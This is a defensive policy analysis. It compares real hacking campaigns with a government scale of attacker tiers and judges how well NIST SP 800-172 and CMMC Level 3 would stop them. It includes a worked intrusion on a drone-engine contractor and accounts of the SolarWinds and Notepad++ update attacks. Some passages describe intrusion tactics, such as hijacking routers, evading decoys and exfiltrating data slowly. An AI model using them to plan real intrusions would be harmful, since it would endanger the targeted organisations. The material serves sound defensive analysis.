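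A grade can't give the probability that a particular company will lose its secrets this year, because that also depends on who wants them and how carefully the staff work. A long period without a detected breach doesn't prove that a defence deserves its grade either. The Board noted that successful exploits have often been in a system for a year or more before investigators find them.

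## Do real attackers fit the tiers?

Reports of attacks since 2013 describe methods that mostly fit the Board's tiers, but the attackers often belong to a different tier than their methods. The table gives five examples. Its tiers are inferences from public accounts, not official ratings.

| Case | Tier of the attacker | Tier of the method |
|---|---|---|
| Salt Typhoon, Chinese hackers who broke into phone companies | V or VI, counting the state behind them | Mostly II |
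| Volt Typhoon, Chinese hackers who target American infrastructure | V or VI, counting the state behind them | IV |
| A government that buys spyware and has no hackers of its own | I, judged by skill | IV |
| Criminals who stole data from users of Oracle's business software | III or IV | III or IV |
| Integrity Technology Group, a company that hacks for Chinese intelligence | At least II for the company, V or VI for the state | I and II |

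### A strong state and old flaws

Salt Typhoon is one of several names that security companies use for a group of Chinese state-sponsored hackers. US officials have alleged that in 2024 the group targeted nine telecom companies, including Verizon and AT&T, and stole phone call audio and a large number of call records, according to Reuters' *US was warned of telecom security risks years before Salt Typhoon*.

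The NSA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI describe the methods in detail in *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide*, an advisory from August 2025. The Pentagon's Cyber Crime Center and agencies from 12 other countries also signed it. The agencies did not adopt the name Salt Typhoon, and they noted that the activity they had seen only partly overlaps with what companies track under that name.

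The hackers had been active since at least 2021. They mainly targeted the large routers that carry a phone company's traffic, and used those routers and the trusted connections between networks to reach other organisations. The agencies warned that the stolen data could let Chinese intelligence services follow people's communications and movements around the world.

The agencies wrote that the hackers were having "considerable success" with publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses, and that investigators had not observed any use of zero-days. The advisory lists these flaws as priorities for defenders, though the list isn't exhaustive. The years come from the flaws' public catalogue numbers.

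- Ivanti's remote access products (2024): a flaw that lets an attacker run commands, often after using a 2023 flaw to get past the login
- Palo Alto Networks firewalls (2024): a flaw that lets a stranger run code without logging in
- Cisco's IOS XE router software (2023): two flaws that attackers commonly use together
- Cisco's Smart Install feature (2018): a flaw that lets an attacker run code from a distance.

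The two Cisco flaws from 2023 show how such a break-in works. The first let the hackers skip the login and create an administrator account, and the second let them run commands with full control of the router. They then added their own internet addresses to the router's list of permitted addresses, opened extra ways in, and sometimes set the router to send them a copy of the traffic. Some of these changes made their later visits appear in the logs to come from inside the network.

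This way of breaking in is Tier II at most, and Tier I if the hackers used somebody else's exploit. Staying hidden in a router takes more knowledge than a Tier I attacker would have. But the whole operation, as the agencies described it, is still well below what the Board thought China could do in 2012.

The most likely reason for the mismatch is that the hackers didn't need more advanced methods. According to Reuters, a June 2022 report commissioned by CISA found "major structural vulnerabilities" in American phone networks, and CISA kept the report from the public for four years. CyberScoop also found basic security weaknesses throughout the industry.

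Using old flaws also let the hackers attack many devices at once, which the agencies said they often did. Suppose each use of a zero-day carries an independent 2 per cent chance that the victim discovers it and tells the maker. The flaw then has about a 90 per cent chance of still being secret after 5 uses, but only a 36 per cent chance after 50. Hackers can try a known flaw on every router they can find because it is no longer secret.

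The agencies called the hackers' first way into networks a "critical information gap", so they may have missed a zero-day. According to a bipartisan House report described by Constantin (2026) in *Chinese carriers never left US networks, House report says*, three Chinese state carriers kept equipment and network links in the United States, and these were connected to the Salt Typhoon hack. If the hackers used them as a way in, that part of the method would be closer to Tier VI, and software updates wouldn't have closed the route.

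### The same state and new flaws

Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group known for targeting American critical infrastructure, also uses zero-days. Researchers at Black Lotus Labs, part of the telecom company Lumen, found that it had exploited them in products from Versa, N-able, Cisco and VeloCloud, and possibly Quest, according to Help Net Security's *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing “Silent Train” relay network* (2026).

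Administrators use these products to control many devices from one place, so an intruder who takes over the management system can skip most of the steps needed when starting from an ordinary office computer. Starting there means working out who the administrators are and moving from machine to machine, and each step might set off an alarm. The reward was therefore large enough to justify using a valuable exploit.

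Volt Typhoon also took care to hide its activity. It sent its attacks through chains of hijacked routers and other devices, a network the researchers named Silent Train. In the early chains, the group used each device for one session, then restored it to its original state. It used this network only to break in, steal data and control its victims' systems, and looked for targets through other channels. In several cases it erased or altered the victim's logs.

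Finding and exploiting several zero-days while running such a network looks like the work of a Tier IV team. The method is still below the highest tier that the state behind Volt Typhoon can reach, because nothing in this account shows the group planting flaws in products before customers received them.

A company therefore can't tell which tier of method to expect just from learning that China may want its files. The tier depends partly on how valuable the files are and partly on how easy the company is to break into.

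### Zero-days for sale

The Board separated Tier II from Tier III by the ability to find unknown flaws. But an attacker can now buy that ability.

A commercial spyware vendor sells governments the means to break into people's phones and computers. For example, a police force with no programmers might enter a journalist's phone number into the vendor's system and then read her messages on a screen. The vendor's staff have already obtained the security flaws the system uses, written the exploits and made them work on her model of phone. When the phone's maker fixes one of those flaws, the vendor has to obtain another.

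A broker buys exploits from the people who write them and resells them to buyers such as intelligence agencies or spyware vendors. Hackers also trade exploits less formally. QTFY, a hacking group that US agencies attribute to a private company in Nanjing, traded them within networks of freelance hackers, according to WaterISAC's *Joint Cybersecurity Advisory Warns of China-Linked Threat Group QTFY Targeting Critical Infrastructure* (2026). Court records show that the company sold hacking services to China's military and its main civilian intelligence agency, according to Defense One's *FBI disables China-linked hacking tools used against US agencies* (2026).

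Google's threat researchers publish a yearly count of zero-days that attackers used. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 90 in 2025, up from 78 in 2024 but below the record 100 in 2023. They could link 42 of the 90 to a type of attacker. The table combines their figures with those in The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* and Decipher's *Google* (2026).

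| Type of user | Zero-days in 2025 | Share of the 42 |
|---|---|---|
| Spyware vendors and their customers | 18 | 43% |
| State espionage groups | 15 | 36% |
| Criminals who want money | 9 | 21% |
| Unidentified | 48 | |

It was the first year Google linked more zero-days to spyware vendors than to state espionage groups. China-linked groups used at least 10 of the 15 in the second row. These figures include links Google considered only likely. If we count only firm links, vendors still lead by 15 to 12, according to Computer Weekly's *Spyware suppliers exploit more zero-days than nation states*.

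The lead may not mean much, because Google couldn't identify who used 48 of the flaws, more than half the total. If state groups hide better than vendors do, they could account for most of those 48. The count also covers only flaws that somebody detected and disclosed.

The table also counts flaws rather than attacks. Breaking into a modern phone can require exploiting several flaws in a row, and some attacks researchers uncovered in 2025 used three or more. Eighteen zero-days might therefore provide six ways of breaking into a phone, each of which a vendor could sell to many customers. Google's definition of a zero-day is also slightly broader than the usual one, because it includes any flaw that attackers used before a fix was public, even if the maker already knew about it.

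Sanctions haven't stopped the trade. Google's researchers wrote in December 2025 that Intellexa, the company behind the Predator spyware, was still using zero-days despite sanctions (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Google warns that "several hundred accounts" have been allegedly targeted*, 2025). Charrier and colleagues describe Intellexa as a prolific "procurer" as well as user of zero-days, which suggests that even a spyware vendor doesn't find all the flaws it exploits.

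Neither side of this trade fits the Board's definitions well. The police force relies on others for its code, as a Tier I attacker does, but it uses an unknown exploit, while the Board's Tier I attackers use known ones. The Board recognised that weak attackers can use sophisticated tools after somebody else has exposed them, but a spyware customer gets the tool while it is still secret.

The vendor has the skill, staff and money of a Tier IV attacker. But Tier IV consists of "criminal or state actors", and a company that sells openly to governments may be neither.

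Suppose an engineer at a drone manufacturer reads work email on her phone. A small country with no hackers of its own could buy spyware that uses a zero-day, break into the phone and copy the drawings attached to her messages. If the manufacturer had ruled out zero-days because the country had never shown it could find one, the company would have prepared for the wrong methods.

### Criminals who mostly fit

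One criminal case is close to what the Board described. A group claiming a connection to the CL0P extortion gang broke into companies that used Oracle's business software, E-Business Suite. The group was exploiting at least one zero-day by 9 August 2025, weeks before Oracle had a fix, and Charrier and colleagues found suspicious activity dating back to 10 July. In late September, executives at many of these companies began receiving emails claiming that the group had stolen their data.

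Like this group, the Board's Tier III attackers use previously unknown methods to steal company data for money, but they sell it to other criminals instead of back to its owners. The group's large number of victims suggests an organised team, which would put the group in Tier IV.

Even here, we can't be sure of the attacker's tier, because using a zero-day doesn't prove that the group found it. In July 2025 another criminal group, whose activity overlaps with the Russian gang Evil Corp's, used a zero-day to get into networks. Google had never seen this group use one before. Other attackers were exploiting the same flaw in the same period. Several groups might have found it independently, or they might have got it from the same supplier.

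State groups share exploits too. Charrier and colleagues noticed that separate China-linked groups had begun exploiting the same newly disclosed flaws sooner, and concluded that the groups were probably getting better at sharing exploits. Previously, only the best-resourced groups had zero-days, and they did not share them.

### A company that hacks for a state

Integrity Technology Group is a cybersecurity company in Beijing. China's Ministry of State Security, an intelligence agency, hired it to help attack universities, government agencies, telecom companies and media organisations, according to *International coalition seizes tools used by cyber firm behind Flax Typhoon* (Greig, 2026). Security companies call the hacking campaign Flax Typhoon.

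US prosecutors say the company and its clients divided the work, according to Help Net Security's *FBI disrupts Flax Typhoon hacking tools used in global cyberattacks* (2026). The company had taken over more than 200,000 internet-connected household and office devices by the time the United States shut the network down in September 2024. It used the devices to help run Microscan, a program it had written to search other people's networks for weaknesses that its clients could then exploit.

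Between April and December 2022, someone used Microscan to scan a power company in South Carolina, airports in Japan and Poland, and gas and power companies in Taiwan. A scan doesn't prove a break-in, but the attackers did get into two Taiwanese universities soon after scanning them, one in August 2022 and the other in March 2023.

Another tool, FishHub, broke into networks through spear-phishing. It then installed software that either gave the company's clients remote access or searched for particular files and sent them to the company's servers. About 20 Taiwanese universities are confirmed victims. The FBI announced in October 2026 that it had seized seven internet domains the attackers used for the two tools.

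None of this required a zero-day. Microscan contained more than 1,300 scripts that tested websites for specific flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Allies Warn of Cyber Threat from China’s Integrity Technology Group*, and the company also used free scanners and guessed passwords. SC Media's *CISA adds five vulnerabilities to exploited list amid China-linked cyber espionage concerns* reported that CISA responded by adding five flaws to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. Their catalogue numbers date from 2015 to 2023, with two from 2015.

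The free scanners are Tier I tools. Writing Microscan and sending spear-phishing emails are Tier II by the Board's definition and example, so the company is at least Tier II. It may be capable of more, but these accounts don't show it.

The Board had warned that a state might lend a proxy methods from a higher tier. This company instead took on routine work for the state. Checking thousands of networks for old flaws takes a lot of time but little talent, so an intelligence agency would not want its few brilliant hackers to spend their days on it. Brett Leatherman, an assistant director of the FBI, said that China relies on such companies to increase the "reach and scale" of its hacking.

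The arrangement also makes it hard to tell who the attacker is. Suppose a university finds that a hijacked security camera in another country scanned its network in March and that somebody stole its email in April. The company may have scanned the network, and a client may have stolen the email. They could belong to different tiers, and the university might not be able to identify either one from its logs.

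### Rating the method and raising the cost

These cases support using the tiers to describe methods. After a break-in, an investigator can often check whether a fix for the flaw existed on the day of the attack, which separates Tier II methods from those of Tiers III and IV. It's much harder to find out whether the intruders discovered, bought or borrowed the flaw, and who was paying them.

The evidence is limited. Three of the five examples involve China, and much of the information comes from the US government and American companies, which investigate some countries more than others. Five examples are too few to show how often an attacker and a method belong to different tiers. None clearly involves a created vulnerability, although attackers did insert malicious code into two software products, SolarWinds and XZ Utils, before users received them.

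The cases also help answer whether it is worth stopping low-tier methods if a strong attacker can switch to better ones. If the phone companies had fixed their routers, Salt Typhoon would have needed another way in. Volt Typhoon's record shows that Chinese hackers can obtain zero-days, so at least some of the nine companies might have lost their data anyway. But a zero-day becomes riskier to use with each extra victim, so the hackers would have had to decide which companies were worth the risk. On the four-grade scale, installing the fixes blocks the methods on the agencies' list but only makes hacking harder for the state behind them.

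Phones provide some evidence that better defences make attacks harder. Charrier and colleagues report that as manufacturers improved their defences, some attackers had to combine more flaws to get the same access. This is one reason the number of zero-days used against phones rose from 9 in 2024 to 15 in 2025. Web browsers' share of all zero-days fell below 10 per cent. The researchers took this as a sign that browser defences were working, although they also thought attackers had become better at hiding.

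But attackers can also choose easier targets. Some broke into a single app, which took fewer flaws than taking over the whole phone. Others attacked business software and equipment, which accounted for 43 of the 90 zero-days, the highest number and share Google has recorded. Many attacked routers and security devices at the edge of a network, most of which can't run the monitoring software that would catch an intruder on an ordinary computer.

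The extra cost shrinks when attackers can share it. A vendor can spread the price of an exploit over many customers, and a state can pass an exploit from group to group. A successful theft may also reduce the cost of the next attack. In 2025 hackers linked to China stole intellectual property from technology companies, possibly including source code, which they could search for new flaws in those companies' products. Stopping low-tier methods still makes strong attackers spend more, but the public evidence doesn't show how much more or how often the expense makes them give up.

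### Other government scales

US government bodies have other ways of rating attackers. NIST's guide to risk assessment, SP 800-30, has five levels of capability, from very low to very high, based on an adversary's expertise, resources and opportunities. It rates intent and targeting separately, as MITRE's Cyber Prep does. Pentagon testers describe the attackers they imitate as nascent, limited, moderate or advanced. Neither scale matches the Board's six tiers one to one, so surviving a test against a "moderate" attacker doesn't show that a system would pass a test at Tier III or Tier IV.

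NIST's levels don't depend on what kind of flaw the attacker uses, which makes them more flexible than the tiers but less useful for choosing a defence. A company that learns it faces a Tier II method knows that installing updates should keep the attacker out. It wouldn't know whether updates would work if it learned only that its adversary had "high" capability.

The spyware customer is also hard to place on NIST's scale, because he has plenty of money but very little expertise, and the scale gives only one rating for capability. He is easier to describe with MITRE's 2018 survey, which splits capability into parts. In its terms, he would be well funded, with an advanced method he bought and a route through the victim's phone.

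## How well does SP 800-172 hold against Tiers I to IV?

In the 2021 edition of SP 800-172, Ross and colleagues warn that an APT may get past a company's outer defences and run malicious code inside its systems despite the best protection. They tell organisations to assume that some percentage of attacks will succeed over a long period. That assumption suits zero-days, because a company attacked with one has to rely on whatever still stands between the intruder and its files.

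### Three strategies and five effects

SP 800-171 is the base. The version the Pentagon uses has 110 requirements and covers routine work such as correcting known flaws. The 2021 edition of SP 800-172 adds 35 requirements, which follow three strategies:

- Penetration-resistant architecture means building a system that is hard to break into and hard to move around in. It covers 19 of the requirements.
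- Damage-limiting operations are the work that staff do to find intruders and reduce the harm they cause. They cover 13.
- Cyber resiliency and survivability means designing a system that can withstand an attack in progress, for example by confusing the intruder. It covers 7.

The numbers add up to 39 because four requirements serve two strategies.

A museum could follow all three strategies by locking each gallery separately, having guards patrol at night and hanging a copy in place of its most valuable painting. A thief who picked the front-door lock would still face the other defenses. Ross and colleagues advise agencies to balance their selection across the three strategies.

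NIST also lists which of five effects each requirement should have on an attacker. The last column of the table gives the best grade each effect could plausibly earn against someone who wants to steal a file. These grades are inferences and do not come from NIST.

| Intended effect | What it means | Example | Best grade against theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redirect | The attacker gives up or pursues the wrong target | He opens a decoy server | Detects and contains it, if the decoy sets off an alarm |
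| Preclude | The attack has no impact | The network refuses his unapproved laptop | Blocks it |
| Impede | He needs more time or effort, or reaches less | He has to get through a second firewall | Only raises its cost |
| Limit | The damage is smaller or shorter | Staff restore the files he altered | Has no answer, if he has already copied them |
| Expose | Defenders notice him and study his methods | An analyst spots a large transfer at night | Detects and contains it, if she acts in time |

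Ross and colleagues caution that no effect is complete, even when its name suggests otherwise. They also list two requirements as having no direct effect on an attacker: giving analysts advanced automated tools and recording why the company chose each security measure.

### Slowing an intruder down

Isolation could do more against a zero-day than any other requirement, but the 2021 edition lets the agency choose how strong the isolation is. In a weak version, software labels sensitive files and restricts where they can go. In a stronger one, engineers view drawings through a remote desktop that blocks file transfers unless two people approve. In the strongest, the drawings are on separate computers with no connection to any other network.

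Only complete physical separation blocks every exploit that has to arrive over the internet. Ross and colleagues note that software isolation can have its own vulnerabilities, and that attackers may consider it a valuable target because of its function.

Diversity means using different products in critical places so that one exploit doesn't work everywhere. For example, many companies let staff connect from home through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted link to the office. NIST suggests that a company could run one maker's VPN inside another's. If an attacker had an independent one in five chance of obtaining a zero-day for each product, he would have a one in 25 chance of obtaining both. But the company would have to maintain two products, and the second would bring flaws of its own. NIST accepts that smaller organisations may find diversity impractical.

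Dual authorization requires two authorized people to approve certain actions, such as changing a server's software or exporting a whole library of drawings. NIST intended it mainly to guard against dishonest employees, but it also helps against an outsider who has stolen one administrator's password. It covers only the actions the company lists, and an intruder who finds a flaw in the program that checks for approvals can bypass it.

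### Finding an intruder and removing him

A security operations centre is a team that watches the company's systems and responds to alarms. It collects records from firewalls, routers and individual computers, so it can connect events that look harmless separately. For example, the team can check a login from an engineer's account against the door records and find that she wasn't in the building. A small company can hire another firm to do this work.

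Threat hunters assume that someone may already have got past the existing defences, so they search for traces such as unusual network traffic or altered files without waiting for an alarm. They often start with clues from earlier intrusions elsewhere, such as the internet addresses an attacker used. Those clues are less useful against a group like Volt Typhoon, which used some of its hijacked devices for only one session, so hunters have to look for odd behaviour instead.

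Deception makes intruders unsure of what they have found. A company can set up a false server, plant passwords that trigger an alarm when used, or mix false drawings with the real ones. It can also plant a file that sends an alert when taken outside the company, which NIST calls tainting. Tainting lets the company detect a theft but may not stop it.

Refreshing means returning a system to a trusted state on a schedule, so the company doesn't need to know whether anyone has broken in. If it refreshes a server every 30 days, an intruder who arrives on a random day has 15 days on average before the refresh removes his program. The refresh doesn't fix the zero-day, so he can use it again, but each new break-in gives the defenders another chance to catch him.

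In a penetration test, friendly experts attack a system to find its weaknesses. They might find an unknown flaw before a real attacker does, though this is more likely in software the company wrote itself than in a commercial router that its maker has already tested. Ross and colleagues note that such a test measures resistance within set limits on time, resources and skill. If three people fail to get in during a two-week test, that is weak evidence that the system would withstand a Tier IV team that can spend a year.

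### A worked intrusion

Suppose a company designs engines for military drones and meets all 35 requirements. It keeps the drawings on a server in a separate part of its network, behind an internal firewall. The server isn't completely cut off because the engineers use the drawings every day from their office computers. An intruder has a zero-day in the device that lets staff connect from home.

The grades below are inferences from the text of the 2021 edition.

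| Step | What the intruder does | Main obstacle | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Exploits the zero-day in the remote access device | A second maker's product behind it | Only raises its cost |
| Movement | Reaches an engineer's computer from the device | Isolation and checks on connecting devices | Only raises its cost |
| Privileges | Steals an administrator's password | Dual authorization | Only raises its cost |
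| Search | Looks for the engine drawings | Decoy files | Detects and contains it |
| Removal | Sends copies out of the company | Monitoring by the security operations centre | Detects and contains it, if staff act in time |

The company has little protection against the initial break-in. The 2021 edition requires devices to prove their identity to each other before they connect, but that doesn't help if the flaw is in the code that handles the connection. The intruder may also be hard to detect, because most devices at the edge of a network can't run monitoring software. If the company uses only one maker's product there, it has no defence against this step.

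The network would reject the intruder's own laptop, because it accepts only recognised devices that appear properly configured. He gets round this by working through the hijacked device, which the network already trusts. The internal firewall still limits where he can go, but if the firewall is the same model as the remote access device, his zero-day may work on both.

Once an attacker controls an engineer's computer, he needs more privileges, meaning permission to do things an ordinary user can't. He waits for an administrator to log in and steals her password. With dual authorization, that password alone isn't enough to export the whole library of drawings. He can still open the drawings one at a time, as the engineers do.

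Searching is risky for an intruder who doesn't know which folders are real. If five of ten similar folders are decoys and he opens three at random, he has a one in twelve chance of avoiding all the decoys. A patient intruder would watch the engineers first and open only the folders they used.

The attacker then has to get the files out. NIST's examples of suspicious behaviour include large file transfers and long-lasting connections, so sending 20 gigabytes in one night might set off an alarm. Sending 200 megabytes a day might look like ordinary traffic, but it would take 100 days. If the company refreshed its systems every 30 days, he would lose access three times before he finished.

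All of this assumes that the drawings must be reachable from the office. If the company kept them on computers with no outside connection, the zero-day would get the intruder into the office network but not to the drawings.

### The odds of passing unseen

Suppose the company has a 30 per cent chance of detecting the intruder at each of the five steps, the steps are independent, and every detection comes in time to stop the theft. The intruder's chance of passing all five undetected is 0.7 to the fifth power, or about 17 per cent, so the company would catch him roughly five times in six.

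Defences that stop a single attempt 83 per cent of the time have about a 16 per cent chance (0.83^10) of stopping ten independent attempts in a row. An attacker who can try ten times therefore has about an 84 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

The 30 per cent figure is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it. With a 60 per cent chance of detection at each step, the intruder would pass unseen about 1 per cent of the time. His chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be about 10 per cent, roughly an eighth of his chance with 30 per cent detection.

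The steps of a real intrusion aren't independent. If the intruder switches off the logs at the start, the analysts may miss everything he does afterwards. If the security operations centre is short of staff, it will be slow at every step. In the extreme case, an intruder who avoids detection at the first step avoids it at every step, and his chance of passing all five is 70 per cent instead of 17. Dependence between steps can also help the defenders, because one alarm may prompt an analyst to look more closely at everything else.

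Attempts aren't independent either. An intruder who fails may learn which action set off the alarm and avoid it next time. But if the defenders find his zero-day and report it, the vendor can fix it. Ten attempts with the same tools may also be little better than one, because a sensor that recognises the tools once will probably recognise them again. An attacker gains most from repeated attempts if he can change his methods between them, which takes the staff and money of a Tier IV team.

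### What the Pentagon enforces

The drone engine company met all 35 requirements, but the Pentagon's certification scheme doesn't ask for that many. The rule for CMMC is in eCFR's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), the government's online copy of its regulations. Level 3 consists of the 110 baseline requirements and 24 from the 2021 edition of SP 800-172. Comparing the two lists shows that the Pentagon left out these eleven:

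- dual authorization for critical actions
- automatic management of passwords on systems that lack stronger logins
- enhanced screening of staff
- diversity of components
- unpredictable changes to operations
- deception
- moving data and functions between locations
- ongoing monitoring for suspicious behaviour
- refreshing systems from a trusted state
- removing CUI that the company no longer needs
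- verifying that critical software, firmware and hardware work correctly.

The omissions fall most heavily on cyber resiliency and survivability. Seven of NIST's 35 requirements support that strategy, and Level 3 keeps only two of them, both of which also count as penetration-resistant architecture. It keeps 14 of the 19 requirements for architecture and 11 of the 13 for damage-limiting operations. It also drops both requirements that NIST lists as redirecting an attacker. Ross and colleagues advised agencies to avoid this kind of imbalance.

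NIST's notes suggest some practical reasons for leaving requirements out. Moving data around makes work for defenders as well as attackers, and mathematical proof that software is correct takes too long for ordinary commercial products. Leaving out the monitoring requirement may matter less than it seems, because Level 3 requires a security operations centre, whose job includes monitoring.

In the worked intrusion, a company that met only Level 3 might not require a second approval to slow the intruder after he stole the password, use decoys to catch him during his search, or ever refresh the server. Its best chance of stopping the theft would be if its security operations centre noticed him moving around or sending files out. The company could add the missing defences voluntarily, but a buyer couldn't tell from the certificate whether it had.

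For the requirements it kept, the Pentagon specified the details that SP 800-172 leaves open. The security operations centre must operate around the clock, but staff can work remotely or on call. A company must be able to deploy an incident response team within 24 hours and must run a penetration test at least once a year. It can isolate its systems physically, logically or both, so the weakest form of isolation may be enough to pass.

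A 24-hour deadline is reasonable for repairing a damaged system, but the staff on duty would have to stop a thief before the response team arrived.

The Pentagon is also introducing the scheme in four phases. It may choose to require Level 3 from the second phase, which starts a year after the first, and intends to require it in all applicable contracts from the third, a year later. It can waive the scheme's requirements for particular purchases.

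### How large is Revision 3?

Revision 3 has about three times as many requirements as the 2021 edition, but sources differ on the total. In *Contractors Should Prepare as NIST Finalizes Enhanced Security Requirements*, the law firm Wiley counts 80 new requirements, 12 withdrawn and 12 significantly changed, which would bring the total from 35 to 103. ComplianceForge, a company that sells compliance documents, gives a total of 115 in its *NIST SP 800-172 Compliance Resource Center*.

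The figure of 115 probably includes the withdrawn requirements, since 35 plus 80 is 115. The September 2025 draft by Ross and colleagues supports this, because it kept each withdrawn requirement under its old number and marked it "Withdrawn". That draft listed 113 entries, of which 101 were active. The final edition appears to have two more, which would make 103 active requirements.

A withdrawn requirement may survive as part of others. For example, the 2021 edition required a trusted store of approved software and settings, and the draft divided that requirement among several others, some of them in SP 800-171. Nine of the 12 requirements withdrawn in the draft are among the 24 that the Pentagon uses for Level 3. If the final edition withdrew the same ones, the Pentagon can't update its scheme just by changing the edition date it cites.

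Several additions in the draft would help against the intruder in the worked example:

- Decoys get a requirement of their own, separate from other kinds of deception.
- The company watches accounts for unusual use, which might reveal the stolen password.
- Staff can open suspicious files in a detonation chamber, an isolated system where malicious code can't do any harm.
- The company stores its logs on a separate system, and two people have to approve moving or deleting them.

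The last of these would have made it harder for Volt Typhoon to tamper with its victims' logs.

Revision 3 doesn't yet affect Level 3. On 8 June 2026, almost four weeks after NIST published it, the eCFR still tied Level 3 to the February 2021 edition. Until the Pentagon updates its rule, a defence contractor could get a new Level 3 certificate without implementing any of the 80 additions.

### Evidence from assessments and tests

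A security requirement can stop attackers only if the company meets it. Before CMMC, the Pentagon relied on bidders' own statements that they met the baseline, according to the Federal Register's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024).

Level 3 is stricter. A company first needs a Level 2 certificate, and then the Pentagon's own assessors check the 24 additional requirements. They use NIST's assessment procedures, which break each requirement into statements the assessors can confirm or reject. If a company fails some requirements, the rule provides for a second assessment to check that it has dealt with them.

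These assessments are meant to show whether a company's defences are in place, work as intended and produce the desired outcome. They are much better evidence than a bidder's promise. But an assessor can confirm that a company has a security operations centre, trained staff and working sensors without finding out whether they would notice a Tier III intruder. Testing that requires someone to attack the company with Tier III methods.

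The annual penetration test could provide such evidence. The testers would have to record which methods they used, how long they spent and how quickly the defenders caught them. A test that used only known flaws would be at Tiers I and II. To imitate Tier III, the company could give the testers control of its remote access device and ask them to steal a marked file. Giving them that control would stand in for a zero-day, so no one would have to find one. Companies have a good reason to keep the results private, since a report of how the testers got in would also help real attackers.

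The Defense Science Board's findings about large contractors and the Pentagon's red teams are older than SP 800-172, so they can't show what its 35 requirements add.

The 2021 edition doesn't report any test results either. Its lists of effects describe what NIST wants each requirement to do. The grades below are based on reasoning about how the requirements work rather than on trials of companies that met them.

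### Grades for Tiers I to IV

The middle column assumes that an agency imposes all 35 requirements of the 2021 edition and fills in the blanks strictly. Both columns assume that the company follows the requirements properly and that staff can still reach the files from the office network.

| Tier of the method | All 35 requirements | The 24 in CMMC Level 3, plus the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| I and II | Blocks it | Blocks it |
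| III | Detects and contains it | Detects and contains it, but with fewer chances to do so |
| IV | Only raises its cost | Only raises its cost |

The grade for Tiers I and II is the most certain. The company has to keep an automated inventory of its equipment, which can show which devices lack the latest updates. It also has to find badly configured devices automatically and remove or quarantine them. A company that did this well would have fixed or disconnected any routers with the old flaws that Salt Typhoon exploited. Phishing is the exception, because training only makes it harder to trick someone into giving away a password. The company has to rely on strong logins and monitoring to stop what the attacker does next.

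The Tier III grade is less certain. A zero-day gets the attacker through the first barrier, but he may then have to use more ordinary methods, such as stealing passwords and searching folders, which leave traces that a well-run security operations centre can find. Level 3 gets the same grade because it keeps that centre, the threat hunters and some form of isolation. But it has no decoys or regular refresh to catch what the analysts miss, so a Level 3 company with slow or overworked analysts would drop to "only raises its cost".

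A Tier IV team can prepare for each barrier separately. It can buy the same security products as the company and practise until its tools no longer set them off. It can also save a second zero-day for the internal firewall. If it fails, it can try again with different methods, so the ten-attempt calculation fits this attacker better than the single-attempt one. Revision 3's longer list of requirements would probably make the team's work slower and more expensive, but the files would still be reachable.

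Complete physical isolation would change the grades for Tiers III and IV to "blocks it" for any attack method that has to arrive over the internet. The attackers would then need another way in, such as help from an insider.

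## How well does SP 800-172 hold against Tiers V and VI?

A Tier V attacker can put a weakness into a product before a company buys it. The company then installs the weakness itself, often in a routine update, so the defenses at the edge of its network don't keep it out.

The 2021 edition of SP 800-172 does cover this danger. It lists tampering, counterfeits and the insertion of malicious code among supply chain risks, and two of its 35 requirements deal with such risks directly. A company has to assess, respond to and monitor them, and keep a plan for managing them.

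Neither requirement limits what the company may buy. Suppose the drone engine company learns that the maker of its remote access device hires unvetted outside programmers. The company can record the risk, add it to the plan and keep buying the device, because accepting a risk is one way of responding to it. Stricter rules would cover what a company must demand from suppliers before a purchase, but the 2021 edition excludes system and services acquisition, as SP 800-171 did at the time.

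The grades below are inferences, as before. They are based on the assumptions that the company meets all 35 requirements and that its engineers can reach the drawings from the office network.

### Tampered software updates

The 2021 edition requires a company to check the integrity of its critical or essential software, using either digital signatures or a root of trust. A software maker signs an update by using a secret key to produce a code that matches only that file. The customer's computer tests the code with the maker's public key, and the test fails if anyone has changed the file since. A root of trust is a component, ideally a chip, that similarly checks the software a computer loads at startup.

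How much these checks help depends on when the attacker alters the update. In a recent case, the attackers acted after the developer had finished the update. Don Ho, who develops the free text editor Notepad++, announced in February 2026 that hackers had broken into the company hosting the program's website. From June 2025, they had redirected some users' update requests to their own server, which sent back malicious software. They kept some access until December. Ho wrote that several researchers thought a Chinese state-sponsored group was probably responsible. His updater hadn't checked downloads strictly enough, and he has since made its checks stricter.

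Checking the maker's signature blocks this method, because the hackers controlled the delivery route but, as far as anyone has reported, not the maker's key. A compliant company might still have been a victim, because the requirement applies only to software on a list of critical or essential products, and few people would think to put a text editor on it. The requirement to keep a trusted store of approved software and check every change to it would have been more useful. A company that applied it strictly would have sent out updates from that store and stopped programs from fetching their own, and so avoided the attack. One that let its engineers update free tools themselves would have had to rely on its analysts to notice the intruder afterwards.

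In the SolarWinds operation, the attackers altered the update before the maker signed it. SolarWinds makes Orion, a program that lets administrators monitor the equipment on a network. Hackers got into the company's systems in 2019, and the US government later identified them as Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. They planted malware on the computer that assembled Orion from its source code. During each assembly, the malware swapped in an altered file and then put the original back, so SolarWinds' programmers saw nothing wrong with their code. SolarWinds signed the altered versions and distributed them between March and June 2020, and up to 18,000 customers installed them.

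The hidden code waited up to two weeks before doing anything, and stayed inactive on networks that appeared to be test laboratories. It then contacted the hackers with messages that resembled Orion's normal traffic. The hackers chose the victims that interested them, moved from Orion to other systems and often read email. In February 2021 the White House said the hackers had compromised nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, roughly 0.6 per cent of 18,000.

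The security company FireEye uncovered the operation in December 2020. Its staff noticed that somebody had registered a second phone for logging in to an employee's account without the employee's knowledge. By then the hackers had stolen the tools FireEye used to test its clients' defences.

Several of the 2021 edition's requirements would have failed here. The altered file would have passed the integrity check because its signature was genuine. Verifying that critical software works correctly might have exposed the file, but a customer can rarely examine a large commercial program that closely. Refreshing the server from a trusted copy would have reinstalled the malicious version, because the trusted copy contained it too.

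Monitoring could have given a warning, though not necessarily a clear one. The Justice Department noticed odd traffic from an Orion server in May 2020, but neither its investigators nor SolarWinds found the cause.

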